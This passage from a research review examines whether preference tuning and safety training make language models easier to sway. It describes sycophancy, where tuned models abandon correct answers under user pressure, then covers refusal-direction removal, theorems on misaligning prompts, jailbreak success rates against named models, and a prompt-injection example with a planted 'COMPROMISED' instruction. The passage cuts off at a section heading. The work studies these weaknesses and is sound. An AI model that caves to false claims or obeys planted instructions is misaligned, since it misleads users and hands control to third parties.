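In the first example, where agreement always earns one extra unit, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ cancels that unit and returns agreement to 30% at every pressure. When high-scoring agreement is rare, no penalty is needed at $\beta = 1$ or $\beta = 2$, but a penalty of 0.47 is needed at $\beta = 3$. A penalty that is enough for light tuning can therefore be too weak for heavier tuning.

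This penalty gives the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary tuned policy among all those that agree no more often than the base model, so it changes the results of tuning as little as possible. But it doesn't remove any sycophancy the base model already had.

The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues do not test their penalty in training. Papadatos and Freedman had tried a similar penalty, with a detector that uses the reward model's internal activity, and found that it reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Simply deleting a single direction from that internal activity may not work. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found sycophancy in five recent reward models. Deleting a direction reduced the models' biases about length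 and expressions of uncertainty, but sycophancy persisted.

Reducing sycophancy can also make a model worse at accepting corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad zeroed 1,000 weights in each of two small open models, selecting the weights using only examples of sycophancy. The models gave in to users less often, but they also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when a reliable source gave them the right one. A penalty that targets only false beliefs should do less of this damage, if the detector can tell which beliefs are false.

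### When an adversary chooses the prompt

The theory describes an ideal optimum that real training only approximates. It also assumes that the reward model stays fixed, but developers can collect new comparisons and retrain it, which could change the gap. Most importantly for manipulation, Shapira and colleagues average over a given set of prompts, while an adversary can look for the prompts that work best.

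Suppose agreement earns an extra unit of reward on 30% of prompts, correction earns it on the other 70%, and the base model agrees 30% of the time on all of them. At $\beta = 3$, the tuned model agrees 90% of the time on the first group and 2% on the second. Its average agreement rate falls from 30% to 28%, but an adversary who picks prompts from the first group succeeds 90% of the time, three times as often as against the base model.

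An adversary can also change how they present a claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 tuned models wrongly agreed in 34% of cases on average when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and in 14% when the user seemed very open to it. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised wrongful agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. An adversary could use both tactics in an ordinary conversation.

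## Do tuned models give way to users more than their base models do?

In theory, preference tuning can make a model easier or harder to sway, and researchers have measured both. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy to the preferences of human raters. Yao and colleagues describe a 2023 rerun of one of Perez's tests that found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models.

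Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but studies from 2026 still disagree, partly because a user can apply pressure at two different moments. If the false claim comes with the question, tuned models mostly switch to it less often than their base models do, at least above a few billion parameters. If the user objects after the model answers, tuned models mostly give way more often than their base models do. Neither pattern holds in every study.

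### Firmness and push

A claim changes a model's answer only if it outweighs the lead that the answer had. Yao and colleagues therefore measure two quantities on multiple-choice questions. *Firmness* is the lead of the model's own answer $a$ over the option $x$ that the user will suggest, and *push* is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

$$\text{firmness} = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{firmness} - \log\frac{p(a \mid \text{claim})}{p(x \mid \text{claim})}$$

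Suppose a base model and its tuned version both start with the right answer:

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Odds on its own answer before the claim | 3 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| Firmness | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| Push | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Odds on its own answer after the claim | 0.7 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Switches? | Yes | No |

The user's claim moves the tuned model twice as far, but only the base model switches its answer. A researcher who counted switches would call the tuned model more resistant, when it was only more certain of its answer to begin with. An adversary could manipulate it by looking for questions on which it is unsure. If the tuned model favoured its answer by only 3 to 1, the same shift would leave the odds at about 7 to 1 against that answer. A model that rarely switches is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

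### When the claim comes with the question

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models with seven or eight billion parameters: OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. For OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, they could also test the steps between the base model and the finished one: *supervised tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then preference tuning with DPO. In each prompt, they put one of 40 sentences before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", or the same claim attributed to a professor or to a stranger who is almost always wrong.

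Tuning made models about two to twenty times as firm, depending on the model family and question set. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four sets, so most of the extra firmness did not come from extra knowledge. The firmer tuned models switched answers less often than their base models, even though the claims pushed them at least as hard.

Tuning made people's claims influence models more in three families. Mentioning an option can itself push a model toward it, so Yao and colleagues compared each claim with the sentence "One of the listed options is B." A claim from the user or a professor pushed the base models about one unit further than this sentence did. It pushed the final tuned OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models two to four units further. In the Llama family, the difference was roughly the same before and after tuning.

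Base models already ranked sources by credibility. Yao and colleagues chose ten pairs of sentences, such as a professor's claim and an unreliable stranger's, and checked whether the tuned models ordered each pair as their base models did. The order matched in 196 of 200 cases.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), a larger study of 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, also found that tuning mainly makes models firmer. Models abandoned a correct answer in 55% of trials when the prompt included an argument from an expert authority, and in 17% to 47% when it included the user's own claim, depending on how sure the user sounded. They almost never did so when the prompt gave only the user's occupation or offered a reward without naming an answer.

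De Marez and colleagues then scored each model under whichever kind of pressure worked best against it. This is close to refitting the attack to each model, although they chose from a short list. By this measure, the tuned model resisted pressure better than its base in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had four billion parameters or fewer. Among models with fewer than seven billion parameters, the worst-case switching rate typically rose by 42 percentage points when tuning weakened the model, but fell by only 9 when tuning helped.

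On identical questions, tuning cut the overall switching rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. Firmness rose by a median of 10.75, which multiplies the odds on the right answer by about 47,000. Push also rose, by a median of 2.7, so the tuned models moved further but started out much firmer. Relative to each model's own range of firmness, tuned models were neither clearly easier nor clearly harder to push than base models.

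This evidence counts against the strong claim for larger models, at least when the user speaks first. But Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found almost the opposite. They gave models seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, wrong worked examples and a fake earlier answer from the model itself. The table counts the questions on which each model first answered correctly and then switched to the option the cue favoured:

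| Family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Four of these base models also appear in Yao and colleagues' study, so the choice of models cannot explain the conflict. The mix of cues may explain some of it, since most of Gupta and colleagues' cues are not claims by a user. The table also gives counts rather than rates, and a base model that did badly on the plain questions had fewer chances to switch. Having fewer chances is unlikely to produce a gap of 500 to one by itself, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

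Qwen2.5 is the exception in the table, possibly because its developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. The base model may therefore already behave like an assistant, which would make differences between the base and tuned models harder to detect. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation.

### When the user objects after the answer

Yao and colleagues also let each model answer first and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This reply gives no reason to change the answer and suggests no alternative. After this reply, the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter, which left three base models to compare. For each model, they grouped the questions it had answered correctly into fifths by firmness.

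On the main set of questions, those three gave up at most 20% of their answers in nearly every group, and almost none of their firmest answers. The finished tuned models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Every tuned checkpoint with a measurable base model gave way more often than that base model did, at every level of firmness.

Naming an alternative had a much larger effect. Tuned models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12–52% of the questions they knew when it came with the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. Most of them also no longer kept their firm answers more often than their less firm ones. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers at every stage of tuning, and the finished Llama and Mistral models changed nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing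 evidence would be less likely to change its firmer answers.

There were exceptions among both tuned and base models. The tuned Qwen2.5 model changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did. The Llama base model changed about half of its answers however firm they were, so base models are not always hard to steer. Still, an adversary who waits one turn can get most of these tuned models to give a chosen answer almost at will.

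Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, found the same tendency in debates. They gave each model a position to defend, and the user then disagreed without offering any argument. The table shows how often a model that had started on its assigned side stayed there after the first objection:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 15% |
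| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 70B | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 100% |

The base model was steadier in five of the six pairs, but the gap was large only for the two smallest models. Some of that steadiness may be repetition rather than resistance to the user, since Hong and colleagues noticed that base models tended to produce the same output from the second turn to the fifth.

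Results on the other two tasks were more mixed. When users tried to justify a stereotype, base models held out longer than tuned ones in five of six pairs, with Gemma as the exception. When a question rested on a false assumption, tuning had no consistent effect. Further training to reason, by reinforcement learning, seemed to help. DeepSeek-R1, which had this training, held out longer than the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 on all three tasks. In debates it kept its position for an average of 4.85 turns out of five, compared with 4.16 for V3.

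In some studies, base models often give way to objections. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, challenged correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, and base models gave way 59–78% of the time. The objections escalated from simple disagreement to claims of expertise, then a justification, then a citation. Such objections present the model with a claim, and base models defer to claims, so the result may be consistent with Yao and colleagues' findings. But Yao and colleagues also cite a study in which base models with three to four billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers under a bare challenge.

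### Which stage of training makes the difference?

If optimization pressure by itself made models easier to sway, they would give way more after each stage of tuning. OLMo-2 followed that pattern when Yao and colleagues challenged its answers with only "Are you sure?", but Tülu 3 gave way most after supervised tuning and less after preference tuning.

Yang and colleagues tested three models, including Tülu 3, at every training stage their developers had published. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer under the escalating objections, and how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral.

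| Test | Model | Base | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | SmolLM3 3B | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| Objections | OLMo 3 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Objections | Tülu 3 8B | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

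Tuning made these models better at keeping correct answers but also more inclined to agree with the user's opinions. On a third test, which measured how much models flattered or validated people who asked for personal advice, scores rose sharply during supervised tuning. Across all three tests, preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, nearly 12 points, came after preference tuning, during reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

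Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised tuning cause most of the sycophancy. They also identified a direction associated with sycophancy in the models' internal activity. On average, the supervised examples activated it about as strongly as the preference examples did, and each model was trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples. But other language models wrote many of those examples, and some of those models had been preference-tuned, so preference tuning could still be an indirect cause.

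A more controlled experiment shows that preference tuning can have a large effect in either direction. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 on 1,000 questions that every model in the study could answer, using 11 different short objections. The model gave way 12% of the time after supervised tuning and 32% after preference tuning. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only about three points at the same stage, but their harsher objections had already made the model give way 61% of the time before preference tuning.

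The cause lay in which models had written the training answers. In about half of the preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The large model gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO trains a model toward whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, and here that included the large model's sycophancy. Blank and colleagues trained the same starting model on these pairs in both directions:

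| Training | Gives way to objections |
|---|---|
| None after supervised tuning | 12% |
| Large model's answers preferred | 35% |
| Small model's answers preferred | 0.6% |

The rate also rose steadily with the number of pairs when the large model's answers were preferred, and it took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the published model's level. Of all the language-model studies, this one comes closest to a fair test of the strong claim, because the starting model, the method and the source of the data stay fixed while the amount of training grows. More optimization made the model easier to sway, but the same method with the labels reversed made it almost impossible to sway. The direction of the effect therefore depended on which answers were preferred, not on the amount of optimization.

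Tülu 3 gave a similar result. Its published preference stage slightly reduced how often it gave way to users, but the rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in its preference data with ones from the same large and small models.

A developer would have had trouble seeing the problem in the data. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly backing down. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time. A developer who checked these pairs for a preference for agreement, as the theory of amplification suggests, would probably have expected tuning to reduce sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help.

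Developers can also choose preference data that makes a model harder to mislead. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on examples of rejecting misleading arguments and accepting valid corrections. The model's accuracy on safety questions after misleading persuasion rose from 4% to 77%.

Earlier tuning may even protect a model from the effects of later training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied consistency training, which teaches a model to answer related prompts similarly, usually with its own outputs as the target. They first made models sycophantic by training them to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems. Those answers were all correct, but the models later confirmed wrong ones too.

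Every model in the experiment was first made sycophantic on purpose. Consistency training then raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama base models and lowered it by 0.2 points in the tuned versions. The base models had never been trained on human ratings. They became more sycophantic because they already gave sycophantic answers consistently, and the training rewarded consistency. The size of the effect may not carry over to models that weren't deliberately made sycophantic.

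### Sycophancy in released models

Hong and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering and agreeable. The case shows that a new version of a widely used model can be more sycophantic than the one it replaces. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because a model can flatter people without giving up correct answers.

Tan and colleagues measured manipulation more directly, by comparing successive releases of three open models. They let each model answer, and then argued for a wrong option over three turns. The newer release abandoned more of its correct answers in all three cases:

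| Older release | Gave way | Newer release | Gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | Llama 3.1 8B | 97% |
| Qwen2 7B | 68% | Qwen2.5 7B | 90% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73% | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 83% |

GPT-4o gave way 51% of the time in the same test. The trend shows that developers were not reliably removing this weakness as they improved their models. It does not isolate the effect of optimization pressure, because successive releases differ in more than the amount of training.

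More recent models vary widely in how much they give way to users. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in October 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both now have successors. Each model played an emergency doctor, and another model played a patient who kept demanding something medical guidelines advise against: a brain scan for a migraine, antibiotics for a viral infection or opioids for back pain. The doctor's instructions included the relevant guideline, and each conversation lasted ten exchanges.

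Some models gave in during all 75 of their conversations and others during none. Seven gave in less than 10% of the time, and six more than half the time. The patient's tactics made little difference, since fear, anecdotes, persistence, confident assertion and supposed research each worked in 35–39% of conversations. What the patient requested mattered more, with models agreeing to 44% of requests for scans but only 27% of requests for opioid prescriptions, perhaps because the harm from opioids is easier to see.

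A model's size, recency and medical exam scores did not consistently predict whether it would give in. The even newer Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, both from the same developer, also differ widely in how often they adopt a user's suggestion. Peng and colleagues tested no base models, so their results cannot show what tuning added. But two of the 19 models they tested followed the guidelines in every conversation, so a heavily tuned model is not necessarily easy to sway.

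## Does safety training make a model easier to misalign on purpose?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and keep to certain values. In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) argue that the better developers get at aligning models with one set of values, the easier it may become for an adversary to turn those models toward the opposite set.

A model is *aligned* with a person or group if it behaves in line with their goals and principles. In this argument, *misaligning* a model means realigning it with opposing values, regardless of which side is right. The article is an opinion piece without experiments, but other researchers have tested parts of the argument.

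### From a sharper distinction to an easier reversal

The argument assumes that a model can avoid bad behaviour only if it can tell bad from good, so safety training sharpens the distinction. Once a model represents that distinction separately from everything else it has learned, an adversary can reverse it and leave the model's other abilities intact. A better-aligned model should therefore be easier to misalign, because it represents the distinction more cleanly.

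Well-aligned models can recognise bad behaviour. In a multiple-choice test about AI behaviour reported in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when answering as a helpful assistant. When asked which answer a misaligned AI would choose, it picked the misaligned one 99% of the time. The test does not show that GPT-5.2 would act on those answers, or that its ability to identify them came from safety training.

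A model's distinction between desirable and undesirable behaviour probably forms largely before safety training. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2023) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two LLaMA base models, which had no safety training. The classifiers distinguished desirable statements from undesirable ones with about 95% accuracy, averaged over 100 kinds of behaviour. Safety training may still sharpen the distinction.

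Whether a sharper distinction is easier to reverse depends on how hard the adversary can push. Picture a model's internal state as a point on a line. States that lead to good behaviour cluster around one centre and states that lead to bad behaviour around another, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model starts in the good cluster and misbehaves if its state ends up past the midpoint. Suppose that safety training moves the centres from 2 units apart to 6:

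| | Centres 2 apart | Centres 6 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves without an attack | 16% | 0.1% |
| Misbehaves after a push of 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Misbehaves after a push of 6 | almost 100% | 99.9% |

The paradox rests on a comparison in which an adversary pushes each model by the full distance between its cluster centres. This succeeds 84% of the time with the weakly aligned model and 99.9% with the strongly aligned one, whose centres are farther apart. If both models are pushed the same distance, the strongly aligned one is harder to misalign. The wider gap does make the right direction easier to find, because the difference between the clusters stands out more from the noise. The paradox therefore applies best to an adversary who has trouble finding the direction but can push as far as they like.

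### Inside the model, through the prompt, or after the answer

West and Aydin describe three routes an adversary could take. Someone with access to a model's internal states could shift them along the direction that separates good behaviour from bad. Someone who can only write prompts could try to talk the model into a different persona. Someone who controls what readers see could use a second model to rewrite the first model's answers.

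A government that cannot train its own chatbot could use the last route by offering citizens a website that forwards their questions to a foreign chatbot and edits the replies to fit the official line. West and Aydin argue that better alignment makes this easier too, because a well-aligned model is a better source of examples for training the system that edits the replies.

Only the prompt route counts as targeted manipulation, which works through channels the system normally accepts. Changing a model's internal states is more like rewriting KataGo's files. An adversary who edits the model's answers does not make the model fail, since it has already answered as its developers intended. The paradox therefore matters to this report's question mainly if safety training makes adversarial prompts more effective.

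### Why a misaligning prompt exists

Wolf and colleagues prove a theorem about prompts, treating a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. The bad part has weight $\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.01$ and no prompt, 1% of the model's text comes from it.

A prompt changes these weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. If the bad part is much likelier than the good part to produce a certain sentence, that sentence in the prompt makes the bad part likelier to supply what comes next. Let $d$ measure how distinguishable the parts are: on text from the bad part, it is the average log of how much likelier each sentence is under the bad part than under the good one. (The paper writes $d$ as β, which already stands for optimization pressure.) After $n$ typical sentences of this kind, the odds on the bad part are about

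$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{dn}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $d = 1$, the odds start at 1 to 99 and become even after about 4.6 sentences.

The theorem scores each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. It guarantees that some prompt will bring the average score of the model's next sentence to within $\varepsilon$ of the bad part's level, or lower. The prompt's length in sentences is

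$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives:

| Weight of the bad part, $\alpha$ | Distinguishability, $d$ | Prompt length in sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 8.3 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 17.5 |
| 1 in a million | 3 | 5.8 |

Making bad behaviour 10,000 times rarer adds only about nine sentences to the prompt, because the prompt's length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$. In this example, if the same training also raises $d$ by a factor of more than 2.1, as tripling it would, the prompt ends up shorter than it was before training.

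The theorem supports the weak claim, since a misaligning prompt exists unless training removes the bad part completely. It supports the strong claim only if training raises $d$ fast enough. Another result in the paper covers best-of-N sampling, in which the developer always picks the best of $N$ answers. If the developer can score behaviour correctly, the prompt length that guarantees misalignment grows by $(\log N)/d$. With $d = 1$, choosing from a thousand answers adds 6.9 sentences, so this form of optimization pressure weakens the adversary's guarantee.

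This all assumes that the model's two parts stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets, although Wolf and colleagues show that the result still holds if $d$ shrinks slowly. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, so the model might recover later in a long answer.

### A prompt that exists may be hard to find

The theorem does not show whether an attacker could find the prompt. The proof samples it from the bad part of the model, which an outsider cannot sample separately from the rest. However, the formula gives an upper limit on the prompt's length, so shorter prompts may work.

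Early experiments showed that automatic searches could often miss successful inputs that existed. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built test cases for GPT-2 that were known to have a successful input. The better of two automatic search methods found one in only 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as much text.

The same method made a chat model with no safety tuning produce toxic text in 61% of cases, but succeeded in only 8% with a tuned version of that model. This difference doesn't establish that tuning made the model much safer, because the search misses most known solutions. When Carlini and colleagues attacked models that also accept images, where searching is much easier, they succeeded every time. Attacks on text have improved a great deal since then.

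### Does tuning make bad behaviour more distinct?

Wolf and colleagues estimated $d$ for the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 13B on two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration. They could not isolate the badly behaved part of a model, so they used a separately trained, badly behaved model in its place. The estimate was between 1 and 2 for the base model and about five times as high for the tuned one.

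A fivefold rise in $d$ alone would cut the prompt's length by 80%, but the tuned model was harder to misalign. The base model gave bad responses after one sentence of the misaligning text. The tuned model gave only good responses at that point, and its alignment broke down after about three sentences.

The formula shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the base model has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $d = 1$, which gives a length of 4.4 sentences. If tuning raises $d$ to 5, the length stays the same only if tuning also cuts $\alpha$ to about one in 80 million. The paper's rough estimates of $\alpha$ for the Llama models run from about one in 66 million to one in ten trillion, so tuning could easily have reduced $\alpha$ enough.

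The fivefold difference is uncertain because it comes from two behaviours in one model family, and because the researchers formatted the misaligning text differently for the base and tuned models. They conjecture that preference tuning makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right prompt, and this remains an open question.

### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence for the paradox is a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests lies largely along one direction in its internal activity. That activity is a list of numbers, and the direction is the average difference between the lists for harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activity made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

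*Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies which found that refusal directions carry over between languages, between text and images, and even between models. Other researchers found that disabling a small set of neurons, with less than 1% of a model's parameters, can destroy its safety training. So safety training often leaves a compact mechanism that someone with access to the weights can switch off. This is consistent with the idea that the distinction is easy to reverse, but it doesn't show that better training makes it easier to reverse.

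Testing that requires comparing versions of one model. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B. One had only its developer's safety tuning, and the other two had further training under disturbances, applied either to the model's representation of the input or deeper inside the network. The researchers computed a refusal direction for each version and removed it, which amounts to a refitted attack. They also measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests lay along just two directions:

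| Version | Difference captured by two directions | Harmful requests still refused after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety tuning | 54% | 20% |
| Further training, disturbed input | 49% | 38% |
| Further training, disturbed interior | 74% | 17% |

The attack worked better when the distinction was more concentrated, as the paradox predicts. But there are only three versions, and the gap between 20% and 17% could be chance. Further safety training also didn't make the model clearly easier to misalign. One kind nearly doubled the refusals that remained after the attack, and the other made little difference.

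An older comparison also found little effect. Carlini and colleagues used altered images to attack an instruction-tuned version and an RLHF version of the same model. Every attack worked on both versions, and the average size of the alterations was almost the same.

### Improving or degrading a model's judgement

Hoang and colleagues tested the paradox more directly by changing how well a model judges safety. They rewarded four models for correctly classifying exchanges as harmful or harmless, and gave copies of the same models random rewards to make their judgement worse. They then used an attack designed to turn a model's own safety judgement against it. The table shows how often it produced harmful answers:

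| Model | Judgement degraded | Original | Judgement improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.9% | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81.5% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Falcon3 7B | 18.1% | 19.6% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.4% | 81.1% | 90.3% |

All eight changes are in the direction the paradox predicts. Each figure comes from only 520 requests, so several of the changes are small enough to be chance, but the fall for Llama is far too large for that. This is the best evidence that training a safety-related skill can itself make a model easier to misalign on purpose, because each comparison uses the same starting model and varies only the training.

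It is still evidence about a single attack. Llama with degraded judgement might do worse against others, and the experiment did not refit the attack to each version. The researchers also trained the models to judge safety, whereas ordinary safety training teaches them to refuse as well. In the paper's formula, the odds of a harmful answer under the attack are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times J$$

where $p$ is the chance of a harmful answer without the attack, and $J$ measures how well the model separates harmful answers from harmless ones. If safety training lowers $p$ from 10% to 1%, the odds without the attack fall by a factor of 11. The attack then becomes more effective only if $J$ rises by more than that. In the experiment, the models' responses to direct harmful requests barely changed, so it shows the effect of $J$ without the benefit of a lower $p$.

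Hoang and colleagues also found that the attack worked better on models with better safety judgement, with a correlation of 0.80 across 30 open models. But the models that resisted it were mostly old or small, and some may have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted, which would be another case of "security by incompetence".

Comparisons between commercial models show why it is risky to rely on one attack. Success with the new attack rose from 79% on GPT-4o to 99% on GPT-5 Chat, and from 78% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 94% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the older attacks became less effective over the same releases. With the strongest of the paper's twelve attacks on each model, success rose from 94% to 99% for the OpenAI models and stayed at 94% for Anthropic's. These figures support the weak claim much better than the strong one, though all of these models now have successors. On Claude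 Sonnet 4.6, a generic component of the new attack succeeded 82.5% of the time by itself, so most of that model's 94% may have little to do with safety judgement.

Some safety training clearly works against the attack. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to recall safety rules and reason about them before answering. The attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with reasoning switched off and 0.2% of the time with the most reasoning. But reasoning alone is not enough, since switching it on in Qwen 3.6 35B raised the attack's success rate from 43.5% to 95.2%.

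### Easier to turn, or more useful once turned?

A base model has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests, even without an attack, so safety training cannot make it less likely to refuse. The strong claim requires judging models by how safely they behave under attack, and by that measure a tuned model that complies 90% of the time may still be safer than its base model. The paradox would therefore have to appear between models with weaker and stronger safety training, rather than between a safety-trained model and its base model.

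The risk also depends on an attacker's access to the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, distinguish people who can only send prompts from people who can retrain a model or alter its internal activity. The refusal direction is a serious problem for a model whose weights are public, but much less of one for a model available only through a company's website, unless someone steals the weights.

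Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish failing to prevent misuse from making it more likely, much as the weak claim differs from the strong one. But they think alignment probably does increase the risk of misuse. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to anyone who gains control of it. Suppose a base model never refuses, but only 10% of its answers are useful to a criminal. A tuned model refuses 70% of the criminal's requests, but 80% of its other answers are useful. The criminal now gets a useful answer 24% of the time instead of 10%, even though the tuned model is much more resistant to criminal requests.

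This is a reason to worry about capable assistants, but it does not support the strong claim, because the model has become more useful, not easier to manipulate. Weakening safety training would not address the worry, since it would leave the same helpful model with fewer refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see robustness research as a partial exception to their trade-off, because it aims to keep a model's behaviour stable rather than give anyone finer control over it.

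### Learning from the prompt as the source

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, instead attributes the weakness mainly to *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt without any change to its parameters. For instance, a model that sees a few English sentences with French translations can translate the next one.

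Some evidence, mostly from small and simplified models, suggests that in-context learning works much like ordinary training. As the prompt gets longer, the model in effect improves at an objective it has inferred from the text. Further training can undo a model's safety tuning, because the tuning changes which abilities the model tends to use without erasing the others. Millière argues that a prompt can do the same temporarily. If so, developers cannot fully remove this weakness without damaging the in-context learning that makes the model useful.

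This account is more favorable to safety training than the paradox is. Millière cites the theorem on misaligning prompts as showing that an attacker needs a longer prompt when a model is better aligned, while West and Aydin cite the same work as evidence for their paradox. The two readings rely on different parts of the formula, in which a smaller $\alpha$ lengthens the prompt and a larger $d$ shortens it. If Millière is right, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) also matter more, because they give an attacker room for a longer prompt.

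The two explanations predict different results. If in-context learning is the source, models with the same safety training should become easier to misalign as they get better at learning from prompts. If the paradox is right, models that learn from prompts equally well should still differ in how easily they can be misaligned, depending on how sharply they separate good from bad. The experiment on safety judgement comes close to testing the second prediction. The models' scores in mathematics and general knowledge changed by less than one percentage point, but the attack's success rate changed, in one case drastically. In-context learning alone would not explain that, though neither score directly measures how well a model learns from prompts.

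Millière adds a cause that does come from tuning. Developers train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can exploit this conflict by presenting a harmful request as one that a kind and helpful assistant ought to grant. A base model has no trained tendency to help for an attacker to exploit.

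## Do stronger and more obedient models fall for planted instructions?

AI agents read web pages, emails and files for their users, and outsiders can plant instructions in that material. This is called *prompt injection*, and it lets an attacker exploit a model's helpfulness without being its user.

*Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, a January 2025 OpenAI study by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, gives a harmless example. The researchers ask a model in which year the scientist Koichi Mizushima received the Kato Memorial Prize. They give it a web page that contains the answer, 1999, but also instructions they have added to reply "COMPROMISED". If the model replies with that word instead of 1999, it has obeyed a third party's instructions rather than treating them as part of the page.

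Developers reward assistants for following instructions, and the user's request and the web page both reach the model as text. Training a model harder to obey its user might therefore also make it more obedient to strangers. But an injection works only if the model accepts the planted instruction as legitimate and then manages to carry it out:

$$P(\text{hijacked}) = P(\text{accepts}) \times P(\text{carries out} \mid \text{accepts})$$

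Suppose a model accepts 20% of planted instructions and can carry out half of those it accepts, so 10% of attacks succeed. If training enables the model to carry out 95% of the instructions it accepts but doesn't change how many it accepts, the success rate nearly doubles to 19%. If the same training also teaches the model whose instructions to follow, so that it accepts only 2% of planted ones, the success rate falls to 1.9%.

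### When better instruction-followers were easier to hijack

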